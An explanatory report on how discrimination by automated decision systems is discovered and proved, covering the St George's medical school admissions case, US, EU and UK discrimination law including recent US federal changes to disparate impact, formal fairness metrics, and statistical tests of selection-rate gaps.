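# Discovering discrimination in automated decisions: audit methods, legal tests and access to evidence

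## Automated decisions and the records they leave

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes decisions about people or advises the staff who make them. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers to shortlist applicants, and public bodies to select benefit claims for investigation. Discrimination law applies to these decisions much as it applies to decisions by humans. It forbids treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, and in many settings it also forbids rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good reason. The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 names nine protected characteristics: race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. American and European Union law protect overlapping lists. Working out whether a system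 breaks these laws takes statistics and legal argument, and both depend on records that the person who suspects discrimination rarely holds.

Discrimination by decision rules built from data is older than computers. *Algorithmic discrimination* (Berendt, 2020) traces it back to redlining, which began in the United States in the 1930s. Surveyors marked some neighbourhoods in red on city maps as poor security for property loans. Residents of these areas, which were predominantly Black, paid more for credit or got none. The map was a decision rule that used neighbourhood as a proxy for race. A proxy is a recorded feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Computer scientists gave the first formal account of discrimination by machine-learned rules in 2008, more than twenty years after a well-documented case of discrimination by software at a London medical school.

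### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to take over the first sift of applications. He found assessing applications slow and hoped that a program would be more consistent than a panel. Most rejections came at this stage. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, about 2,500 people applied each year, the assessors rejected three quarters of them on paper, and about 70% of those interviewed got an offer.

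Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote their criteria into code, and adjusted the code until its gradings resembled theirs. In 1979 the school had the program and the panel grade the same applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, gives the correlation between the two as 90–95%. IEEE Spectrum reports that they agreed 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different statistic, but by either measure the program closely reproduced the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

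Because the software closely copied the panel's decisions, it also copied the panel's prejudices. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth, sorting people into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". It seems not to have needed to deduce sex. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, remembers questions about both gender and ethnicity on the operator's screen, so it is unclear whether the software or the clerk sorted applicants by ethnicity.

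In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) describes how he found out. In November 1986 he walked past an open office door and saw an administrator, William Evans, processing application forms. Collier asked him to enter the half-finished application on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. The same applicant entered as female and non-Caucasian scored 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. IEEE Spectrum reports that the later inquiry found penalties of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman, which add up to the 18-point gap.

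Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the same figure for non-Caucasian applicants alone, in a single year, so 60 is best treated as an upper limit of uncertain scope. The commission could have served a formal notice on the school but chose not to. The school offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected.

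From outside, St George's had looked better than its neighbours because about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge gives part of the explanation. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37% had come in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill empty places after exam results, compared with 11% of the Caucasians. Some applicants with good enough grades were evidently getting in through clearing, which bypassed the program. The bias therefore did not show in a headcount of students, and nobody could calculate rejection rates by ethnicity because no form recorded it.

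The program made up for the missing statistics. Anyone with access to it could read the penalties in the code or, as Collier did, run one application twice with only the sex and ethnicity entries changed. No one can run that test on a selection panel, because its members would remember the application and know they were being tested. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* illustrates how much work proof can take without a program to examine. It followed 6,901 people who applied to the country's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other predictors, it found applicants from ethnic minorities 1.46 times less likely to gain a place (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin itself did, and the researchers took this to imply direct discrimination, that is, worse treatment because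 of the characteristic. The study is good evidence about the system as a whole, but it cannot show why a particular school refused a particular person, which Collier's test came close to doing in a few minutes.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, quote the commission's report on St George's and describe how Franglen deliberately put in negative weightings for "female" and "non-Caucasian" so that the program's output would match the selectors' choices. Later writers often retell the case as an early example of machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the program as learning from old admission files which characteristics went with a place. The first account is better documented, and the difference matters for proof. A hand-written rule like the one at St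 George's has an author and a line of code to point to, whereas machine learning, in which software finds correlations in past data and builds the rule itself, may offer neither. Berendt notes that programmers can sometimes remove a bias directly from rules that humans wrote, but that bias in learned rules tends to work indirectly and is far harder to check for.

### One loan application, from past records to decision

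St George's wrote its own software and ran it in-house, but today several organisations often share this work. A vendor builds the system, a deployer uses it to make decisions about people, and a data supplier, such as a credit bureau, provides additional data. For example, a bank may assess a loan applicant with a scoring system it bought from a vendor.

A bank's automated loan decision draws on records of loans it made years earlier. For each past borrower, the bank has a file of what it knew at the time and what happened afterwards. It knows much less about the people it refused, since they never had the chance to repay.

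The builder then has to choose what the system should predict. "Good customer" is not a quantity, so the builder picks something countable, such as three missed payments within two years, and labels every old loan yes or no. This choice can matter a great deal, because a program that perfectly predicts past selections will repeat them, including their faults. At St George's, the target was whether the panel had liked an applicant, and nobody checked the scores against who became a competent doctor.

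The inputs, which engineers call features, come next: income, years in the current job, previous debts, postcode. Builders often leave out protected characteristics to stay within the law, but proxies can reveal the same information. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give a hypothetical example that no reader of a feature list would spot, in which 90% of the people who drive a certain car model, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. Even when features have no link to a protected group, a system that uses them judges each person by how others with the same features behave. Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael (2016) give the example of a lender that marks down a reliable payer because other customers of the same shop pay late.

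Once the labels and features are set, a learning algorithm searches the old files for combinations of features that are associated with the label, and produces a model. In Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius's simplified example, a model amounts to a statement that a person with characteristics E, F, G and H has a 5% chance of not repaying a loan. Real models may weigh hundreds of features at once.

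Given the new applicant's details, the model returns a score, say that same 5%. The bank turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, for instance by refusing everyone above 4%. Berendt emphasises this step from description to use. A program that classifies women as earning less than men may accurately describe an unequal world, but it becomes biased when an employer uses it to propose lower pay for women.

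Many deployers add a human reviewer for borderline or contested cases. Whether that person weighs the file or just clicks through it is a question of fact, which will be hard to answer later unless the system logs overrides and the time spent on each case. The bank then sends its decision, and if it lends, the repayments become training data for the next model. This kind of feedback can happen quickly. In 2013, Google's advertising system showed advertisements suggesting an arrest record more often beside searches for African-American-sounding names. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the system learned this pattern from users' clicks on advertisements.

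Each stage leaves a record, though contracts vary in who keeps it.

| Stage | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Old applications, decisions and outcomes | Deployer, or a vendor that pools data from many clients |
| Outcome to predict | Definition of the label, notes on why the builder chose it | Vendor |
| Features | List of inputs | Vendor |
| Features | Values for each applicant | Deployer and data supplier; the applicant knows what he or she supplied |
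| Model | Code, weights, test results | Vendor |
| Score | Log entry with score, date and model version | Vendor if it runs the system as an online service, otherwise deployer |
| Threshold | Configuration setting, lending policy | Deployer |
| Human review | Case notes, overrides | Deployer, if anyone kept them |
| Decision | Letter or notice | Applicant and deployer |

The applicant has the least evidence, often just a copy of the form and a letter of refusal, which cannot show how the bank treated anyone else. The bank can compare its decisions across groups if it knows who belongs to which group, but it may not know why the model scores people as it does. The vendor is better able to explain the scores, but it may never have seen the final decisions. It may also refuse to let others examine the model, claiming it is a trade secret.

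### Black boxes and accountability

People disadvantaged by these divisions tend to call the system a black box. The Oxford dictionary definition that Staab and colleagues quote covers systems whose workings are "hidden or not readily understood", and these two problems call for different remedies. A court can order a company to reveal hidden workings, but that won't make a model with millions of weights intelligible. An investigator with full access to the model may still have to learn what it does by feeding in cases and watching the results. A black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs, can help with both problems if the auditor is allowed to run the system or see its decisions.

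The St George's case shows that even a readable program can work as a black box if nobody reads it. When Collier asked the dean how the school selected its students, the dean told him that he would not understand the program. Evans had raised the discrimination internally in 1984. According to a confidential memo that Collier quotes, his line manager told him that such matters "should be kept confidential". A senior committee had reviewed the program before its formal adoption and seen nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, however, staff who reviewed it noticed the rules on names and birthplaces, and Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal. The school later said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element.

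The school lacked algorithmic accountability, meaning settled rules on who must explain an automated decision, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is bad. In 1984 a junior administrator gave an explanation to his manager, it went no further, and only the applicants suffered as a result. Two years later the school had to answer to an outside body with legal powers. The commission recommended, among other things, that everyone who takes part in selection should find out what the program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also asked for a question about racial origin on the national application form, and monitoring of home applicants by race began in 1990.

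Some researchers also want to automate part of this checking. Their work belongs to legal informatics, the study of how computers can represent and process legal rules and information. In a 30-day feasibility study at the University of Southampton, Staab and colleagues planned a formal model of the norms against bias, with metrics to tell when a system violates them. Such a model would have to cover more than arithmetic, because an inquiry into an automated system must answer four questions: whether there is a disparity between groups, what causes it, whether the deployer can justify it, and whether the person asking can get the evidence. The first requires many decisions and the group membership of the people they concern, and the second requires the labels, features and model. The third depends on what the deployer was trying to achieve and whether another method would have served as well.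 Collier started with the second question and saw the cause on a screen before anyone had counted the applicants it had denied an interview. He could do so because the school owned its program and a colleague was willing to run it for him, whereas someone with only a letter from a bank has to start by getting the evidence.

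## What a discrimination claim must prove, and how far that can be computed

The evidence a refused applicant needs depends on the claim. American, European and British law each offer one claim about the reason for a decision and another about its effects, but they differ on who must prove what. This matters most when one side holds all the records. If a bank must prove that its scoring model serves a good purpose, it has to disclose its records or lose on that issue, but if the applicant must prove that the model doesn't, the bank can wait for the applicant to produce evidence.

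### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment must prove that the employer treated her worse because of one of these characteristics, which in practice means proving intent. Employers rarely put a discriminatory motive in writing, so since *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) the courts have let plaintiffs prove intent by ruling out lawful explanations. In a typical hiring case, the plaintiff shows that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking for candidates. The employer must then give a lawful reason for rejecting her, but need not prove that it was the real one. The plaintiff wins if she persuades the court that the reason is a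 pretext for discrimination.

A hand-written penalty like the one at St George's would be strong evidence of intent. Intent is much harder to prove for a learned model that never received the applicant's race, because perhaps no one meant to discriminate.

Disparate impact claims do not depend on intent. They go back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

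In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) the Court made such claims harder. An Alaskan salmon cannery had mostly non-white workers on the canning line and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Court held that this contrast proved nothing by itself, and that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity. It also held that an employer only has to produce some evidence of a business reason, leaving the plaintiff to disprove it. Congress reversed that second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and kept the requirement of a specific practice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the procedure that resulted:

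1. The plaintiff proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that an alternative practice would have less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose a screening score passes 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The plaintiff has to show that the score, not an earlier or later part of the process, produces this gap. The employer then has to show that the score measures something the job requires. If the employer shows this, the plaintiff might offer a version of the score that omits one input, passes 52 of the women and predicts performance equally well. To build that version, she would need the model, or at least the data behind it.

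Under an exception in the 1991 Act, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This could help in cases about software, and a model that combines hundreds of inputs is an obvious candidate.

### Housing, credit and age

The Supreme Court extended disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), by five votes to four. It warned that a statistical disparity alone is not enough, and told lower courts to require "robust causality" between the defendant's policy and the disparity. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has its own rule for these cases, with a sequence of burdens close to Title VII's. Under the rule, the defendant must prove that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.

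Disparate-impact claims have always had a weaker legal basis in credit than in employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 contains nothing like the passage Congress added to Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers disparate impact. For decades, lenders took the risk of such claims seriously mainly because Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised them.

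The federal age discrimination law also covers disparate impact, as the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the employer has an easier defence. It only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. If it does, the worker cannot win by pointing to a better alternative. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring these claims. Whether an older applicant rejected by a screening program can sue over its effects may therefore depend on where the case is heard.

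### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

EU directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010 define direct discrimination as less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Motive is irrelevant. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court ruled against a Jewish school in London that gave priority to children it recognised as Jewish by descent. A majority of the judges found direct race discrimination, for which Lady Hale wrote that "the law admits of no defence", although nobody had accused the school of racial hostility.

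*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) rejects, for Britain, the common assumption among American writers that direct discrimination claims will rarely work against software. A British claimant need not prove intent, and deleting the protected characteristic from the inputs does not protect the deployer if another feature corresponds to it exactly, as state pension age did with sex when it differed for men and women. A lender that treats women worse because of their sex also cannot justify doing so by showing that its statistics are accurate. Age is the main exception, because the Equality Act allows employers to justify direct age discrimination and lets financial firms use age to price risk.

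Indirect discrimination concerns neutral rules, which the Equality Act calls a "provision, criterion or practice". The claimant must identify the rule and show that it puts, or would put, people with her characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. She must also show that it puts her at that disadvantage. The respondent must then prove that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. No statute gives a figure for "particular disadvantage". Sargeant and Magnusson note that British courts have resisted fixed statistical thresholds, and that claimants do not always need statistics.

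The claimant also does not have to explain why the disadvantage arises. The UK Supreme Court decided this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), which concerned a skills test that civil servants had to pass to qualify for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to show the reason, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Someone facing an opaque model is in much the same position. She can show that the score puts her group at a disadvantage without finding out which inputs are responsible.

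In both the EU and the UK, the burden of proof shifts to the respondent once the claimant has a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination took place. A refusal to disclose evidence can sometimes contribute to those facts. The respondent then has to prove that it did not discriminate, whereas an American employer accused of disparate treatment only has to give a reason. The burden also differs when there may be a less harmful alternative to an employer's rule. In the United States, the plaintiff has to find and prove the alternative. In Britain, the employer has to prove that its rule was necessary, and the existence of an alternative counts against that claim.

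### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability to the maximum extent possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the order's effect on each protection has depended on how much of it came from Congress and how much from agencies.

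The order has most affected programmes that receive federal money, such as schools and transport systems. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination in these programmes, but Congress did not include disparate impact in it. Agencies added that by regulation, and since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private plaintiffs have had no right to sue under those regulations. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact provisions in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*), the Transportation Department in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Where an agency has rescinded its provisions, Title VI covers only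 intentional discrimination.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A borrower can still argue that the Act itself covers discriminatory effects, but has no current regulation or Supreme Court decision to cite. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices lenders, has abandoned disparate-impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

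In housing, HUD proposed in the Federal Register on 14 January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations. Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework* explains that HUD would leave the courts to work out the standard. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so its existing rule formally stands. But it had already told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination. Even after a repeal, tenants and borrowers could sue for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act as the Supreme Court read it in 2015. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* reasonably argues that these suits would become more complex without a rule setting out the burdens.

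Congress has left agencies the least discretion in employment, because the three steps are in the statute. In that area, the administration has turned to the Constitution.

### The Justice Department's opinion and its critics

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The Office argues that the Constitution bars the government, except in very narrow circumstances, from discriminating by race or pushing private employers to do so. It reasons that nearly every hiring method has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that faces liability for such disparities has a strong incentive to reduce them by taking race into account. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam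 because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself discrimination.

To avoid the constitutional conflict, the Office would turn disparate impact into a way of detecting probable intent. It draws support from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar manner. The Office proposes three restrictions:

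- Employers would meet the business necessity test by showing that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job related from the start.
- Plaintiffs would have to show, from their first court filing onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- Plaintiffs would have to prove that an available alternative has less impact and serves the employer just as well, including on cost.

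These rules would make most hiring software very hard to challenge. A vendor could probably find some plausible link between its score and the job. The plaintiff would have to prove a rival system's cost and performance, usually without having seen the vendor's system.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They add that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci*, that *Callais* concerned drawing electoral districts by race, and that the Office offers no evidence that employers respond to the law by making racial decisions.

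The critics have a much better case on the wording of the statute. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and the act defines that word as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with that definition. The Office also paraphrases the clause on alternatives with "equally effective" inserted in square brackets, though the clause does not contain those words. Congress tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office's position on alternatives is therefore weaker than it looks, although a 1988 plurality opinion that took costs into account gives it some support.

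The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. The majority in *Ricci* expressly left the question open, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Court warned that liability based on numbers alone could lead defendants to adopt quotas. In *Griggs*, the lower courts found no discriminatory intent, which supports the critics. But Duke Power had a history of strict segregation and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect, and the Office uses these facts to argue that the case was about likely intent.

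### What plaintiffs and states can still enforce

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides federal agencies, but Husch Blackwell stresses that it does not amend Title VII or bind any court. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, but they lose a great deal if the EEOC will not take up their complaints. The agency can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins, whereas an individual must first get past the employer's attempts to have the case dismissed.

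Other agencies have acted on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC voted on 28 October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers about the disparate impact of criminal background checks.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures are the larger target. Four federal bodies adopted them in 1978 to set out how an employer can show that a test measures what the job requires. They also include the four-fifths rule, a rough check on differences in selection rates. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that they demand far too much, including between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans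 to repeal them in two parts. The agency scheduled final action on the interpretive part for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The record-keeping part was only at the proposal stage in July, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that the government had just extended that part's approval to June 2029.

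Repeal would affect liability less than employers might hope, because Title VII would still require them to justify a test with a disparate impact, and they would lose an officially approved way of doing so. National Law Review says courts may still treat the Guidelines' methods as persuasive, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

States can also enforce their own laws, some of which go further than federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. A company that hires nationwide has to follow these rules regardless of federal policy.

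The former officials are particularly worried about AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) draws on her time as EEOC chair to argue that Title VII already sets the right test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Her argument is strongest for learned models because intent is so hard to find in them. If the courts adopted the Office's reading, a model could reject one group far more often than another for reasons nobody can explain, and the employer would probably win.

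### The case against automating equality law

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that these tests, as they stand in European law, are not precise enough for a deployer to write them into software and check every decision as it is made.

1. EU equality law leaves its main terms open. The directives forbid rules that cause a "particular disadvantage" but do not fix whom to compare, which harms count or how large a gap must be.
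2. Judges fill these gaps case by case. They look at the people a rule affects, the setting and the available evidence, which may be statistics or just common knowledge.
3. This flexibility is deliberate. It lets courts respond to new forms of discrimination and to differences between countries.
4. A fairness metric needs the same choices in advance. Somebody has to pick the groups, the outcome and the threshold before a computer can calculate anything.
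5. Any fixed metric will therefore conflict with some judgments, and a system built around it would take over decisions that belong to the courts.

*Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. Women qualified at 89% of the men's rate, a seemingly modest gap, but they were 38% more likely to go without protection, because 31.1% of them failed to qualify against 22.6% of men. The European Court of Justice thought in 1999 that the figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference. A year later a majority in the House of Lords accepted that the persistent gap was enough to require a justification, and then found the rule justified. A program could have computed either ratio, but it could not have determined which one to use or how the judges would assess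 it.

The authors think statistics are more necessary when discrimination is automated, because it can disadvantage people in ways that neither victims nor judges would notice by intuition. They propose that deployers routinely publish conditional demographic disparity, a measure that compares groups after allowing for relevant differences, and that courts interpret it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from open terms to a ban on automation. Lawyers routinely handle open terms with rules of thumb, and a company could reasonably program a cautious threshold that triggers human review. The argument works well against software that certifies a decision as lawful, but much less well against software that flags a decision for review.

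### Sargeant and Magnusson's formalisation

Sargeant and Magnusson also think that the usual fairness metrics match the law badly, but they respond by building a better model of the law. They start from statistical decision theory. A bank has features *x* for each applicant and must choose an action *a*, to lend or refuse, without knowing the outcome *y*, whether the applicant will repay. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *u(y, a) × p(y | x)* over the possible outcomes, where *u* is the bank's gain or loss and *p* is the probability of each outcome given the applicant's features. If a loan earns £4 when repaid and loses £96 on default, lending is profitable on average only when the chance of default is below 4%.

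Either factor can introduce discrimination. A bank might demand a higher expected profit from one ethnic group, which changes *u* and is prejudice in the ordinary sense. Or its model might make different predictions for that group, and whether that is lawful depends partly on whether the predictions are correct.

To deal with that second possibility, Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a true probability for each person, the one a modeller would have with all the relevant facts. The model's error is the predicted probability minus the true one:

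*ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x*<sub>true</sub>*)*

Their proposed standard, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same in every protected group among people with the same legitimate features:

*E[ε | group, legitimate features] = E[ε | legitimate features]*

Suppose two groups of equal size have similar incomes and debts, but 10% of group A and 4% of group B would default. A model that predicts exactly these rates treats the groups differently but has no error in either. A model that predicts 7% for everyone satisfies conditional statistical parity, a common fairness metric that requires equal average predictions for people with the same legitimate features. Yet it overstates group B's risk by three points and understates group A's by the same amount. A bank with a 5% threshold would refuse everyone in group B, although their actual default rate is below the threshold.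 Conditional statistical parity is equivalent to requiring equal average errors only when the groups have the same true risk, because the true probabilities then cancel out of the comparison.

This fits indirect discrimination better than simple parity does, since British courts accept real differences as part of a justification. It also assigns responsibility sensibly, because the modeller is responsible for errors that come from poor data or a poor model, but not for uncertainty that would remain even with perfect information.

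However, nobody observes the true probability. A bank can compare predicted and actual default rates within each group, but only for the people it lent to. The outcome may also be a poor measure of what the deployer cares about, as the panel's approval was at St George's. Sargeant and Magnusson add a separate term for that mismatch and treat a difference between groups as a warning sign.

### A credit refusal in Finland

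These formulas help in cases like one that Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided in March 2018. A credit company had refused a man credit for an online purchase after scoring him on statistics for people of his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It had not examined his income or finances. The tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It held that this was direct discrimination on several grounds and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban.

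In Sargeant and Magnusson's terms, the bank's utility was the same for everyone and the discrimination came from the model. The model's use of sex and language is easy to detect by changing one input and running it again, as in Collier's test at St George's, but the law determines what follows. Under UK rules, the use of sex would be direct discrimination even if Finnish men really do default more often, so estimation parity would not be a defence. Age would probably fall under the exception for financial services. Mother tongue is not a protected characteristic in Britain, so a claimant would probably have to argue that its use disadvantages people of a particular national or ethnic origin. Place of residence would raise a similar argument. The size of the model's error would matter only for language and residence, because those are the only uses the lender could try to justify.

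So the same calculation has different legal consequences for each of the four inputs. Sargeant and Magnusson can represent those differences once a lawyer has supplied them, which is a real advance on treating every disparity alike. But much of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's case still stands, because the formulas take legal judgments as inputs.

| Legal element | Measurable quantity | What stays a judgment |
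|---|---|---|
| Less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic | Change in the output when only that characteristic changes | Whether it was the reason for the decision; in the US, whether anyone intended it |
| Comparator | Number of people in each group whom the rule affects | Who is in a comparable position |
| Disparate impact or particular disadvantage | Gap or ratio between selection rates, and the probability that it arose by chance | Which measure to use and how large a gap is enough |
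| Causation by a specific practice | Selection rates with and without the practice | What counts as one practice |
| Real differences between groups | Difference in the model's average error, estimated from known outcomes | Which features are legitimate and whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy |
| Job-relatedness or legitimate aim | Correlation between the score and later performance | Whether the aim is acceptable and how strong the link must be |
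| Alternatives and proportionality | Accuracy, cost and disparity of each option | How much accuracy or money to give up, and whether to use an algorithm at all |
| Burden of proof | None | Whether the facts call for an answer |

The result depends most on which features are treated as legitimate. Sargeant and Magnusson use the example of postcodes, which a home insurer can fairly use to estimate flood risk but which should be irrelevant to a university judging an applicant's merit. If the university counts postcode as legitimate, it will compare applicants only with others from the same area, and a penalty on poor districts with large minority populations will not appear in the figures.

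## Measuring a difference in outcomes between groups

A claim about effects usually begins with a comparison of how often each group got the favourable result in past decisions. The calculation takes minutes if every decision has a group label, but many deployers never record race or disability and have to estimate it. The two sides then argue about how to express the gap and which people to include.

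### Formulas for the gap between two groups

Suppose a screening program passes 12 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 60% for men and 40% for women. Write *p₁* for the higher rate, *p₂* for the lower, *n₁* and *n₂* for the numbers of people in each group, and *p̄* for the selection rate of both groups together. The usual measures are:

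- Rate difference: *p₁ − p₂*
- Adverse impact ratio: *p₂ / p₁*
- Odds ratio: *[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]*
- Two-proportion z-test: *z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

The odds ratio compares the odds of passing, which are 12 to 8 for men and 8 to 12 for women. The result, 0.44, looks worse than the adverse impact ratio of 0.67, although both describe the same decisions. Statisticians like the odds ratio because it follows directly from logistic regression, a standard method for separating the influence of several factors on a yes-or-no outcome (Žliobaitė, 2015, *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*).

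The z-test checks whether chance could plausibly explain a gap in pass rates. Even if a program gave men and women the same probability of passing, their pass rates would usually differ a little in any batch. The denominator of the formula is the typical size of these chance gaps, and z is the observed gap divided by it. Lawyers call z the number of standard deviations. When z is 1.96, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time.

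A second program, run on far more people, passes 9,500 of 10,000 men and 9,300 of 10,000 women.

| Measure | 12 of 20 v 8 of 20 | 9,500 of 10,000 v 9,300 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 60% and 40% | 95% and 93% |
| Rate difference | 20 points | 2 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| z | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | −10 to 50 points | 1.3 to 2.7 points |

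The small batch has a low ratio, but it is weak evidence that the program favors men. Passing two more women would raise the ratio to 0.83, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in five. Fisher's exact test, which counts every possible outcome instead of approximating as the z-test does, gives a probability nearer one in three. The batch doesn't show that the program is fair either, because the confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from a 10-point advantage for women to a 50-point advantage for men. If the program went on to pass 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would reach 2.0.

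In the large batch, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in a billion, but many people would call a gap of two percentage points trivial. As in *Seymour-Smith*, the gap looks bigger when we count failures, because 7% of women fail compared with 5% of men, which makes the women's failure rate 40% higher.

### The four-fifths rule and the two-standard-deviation convention

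Under the four-fifths rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC plans to repeal.

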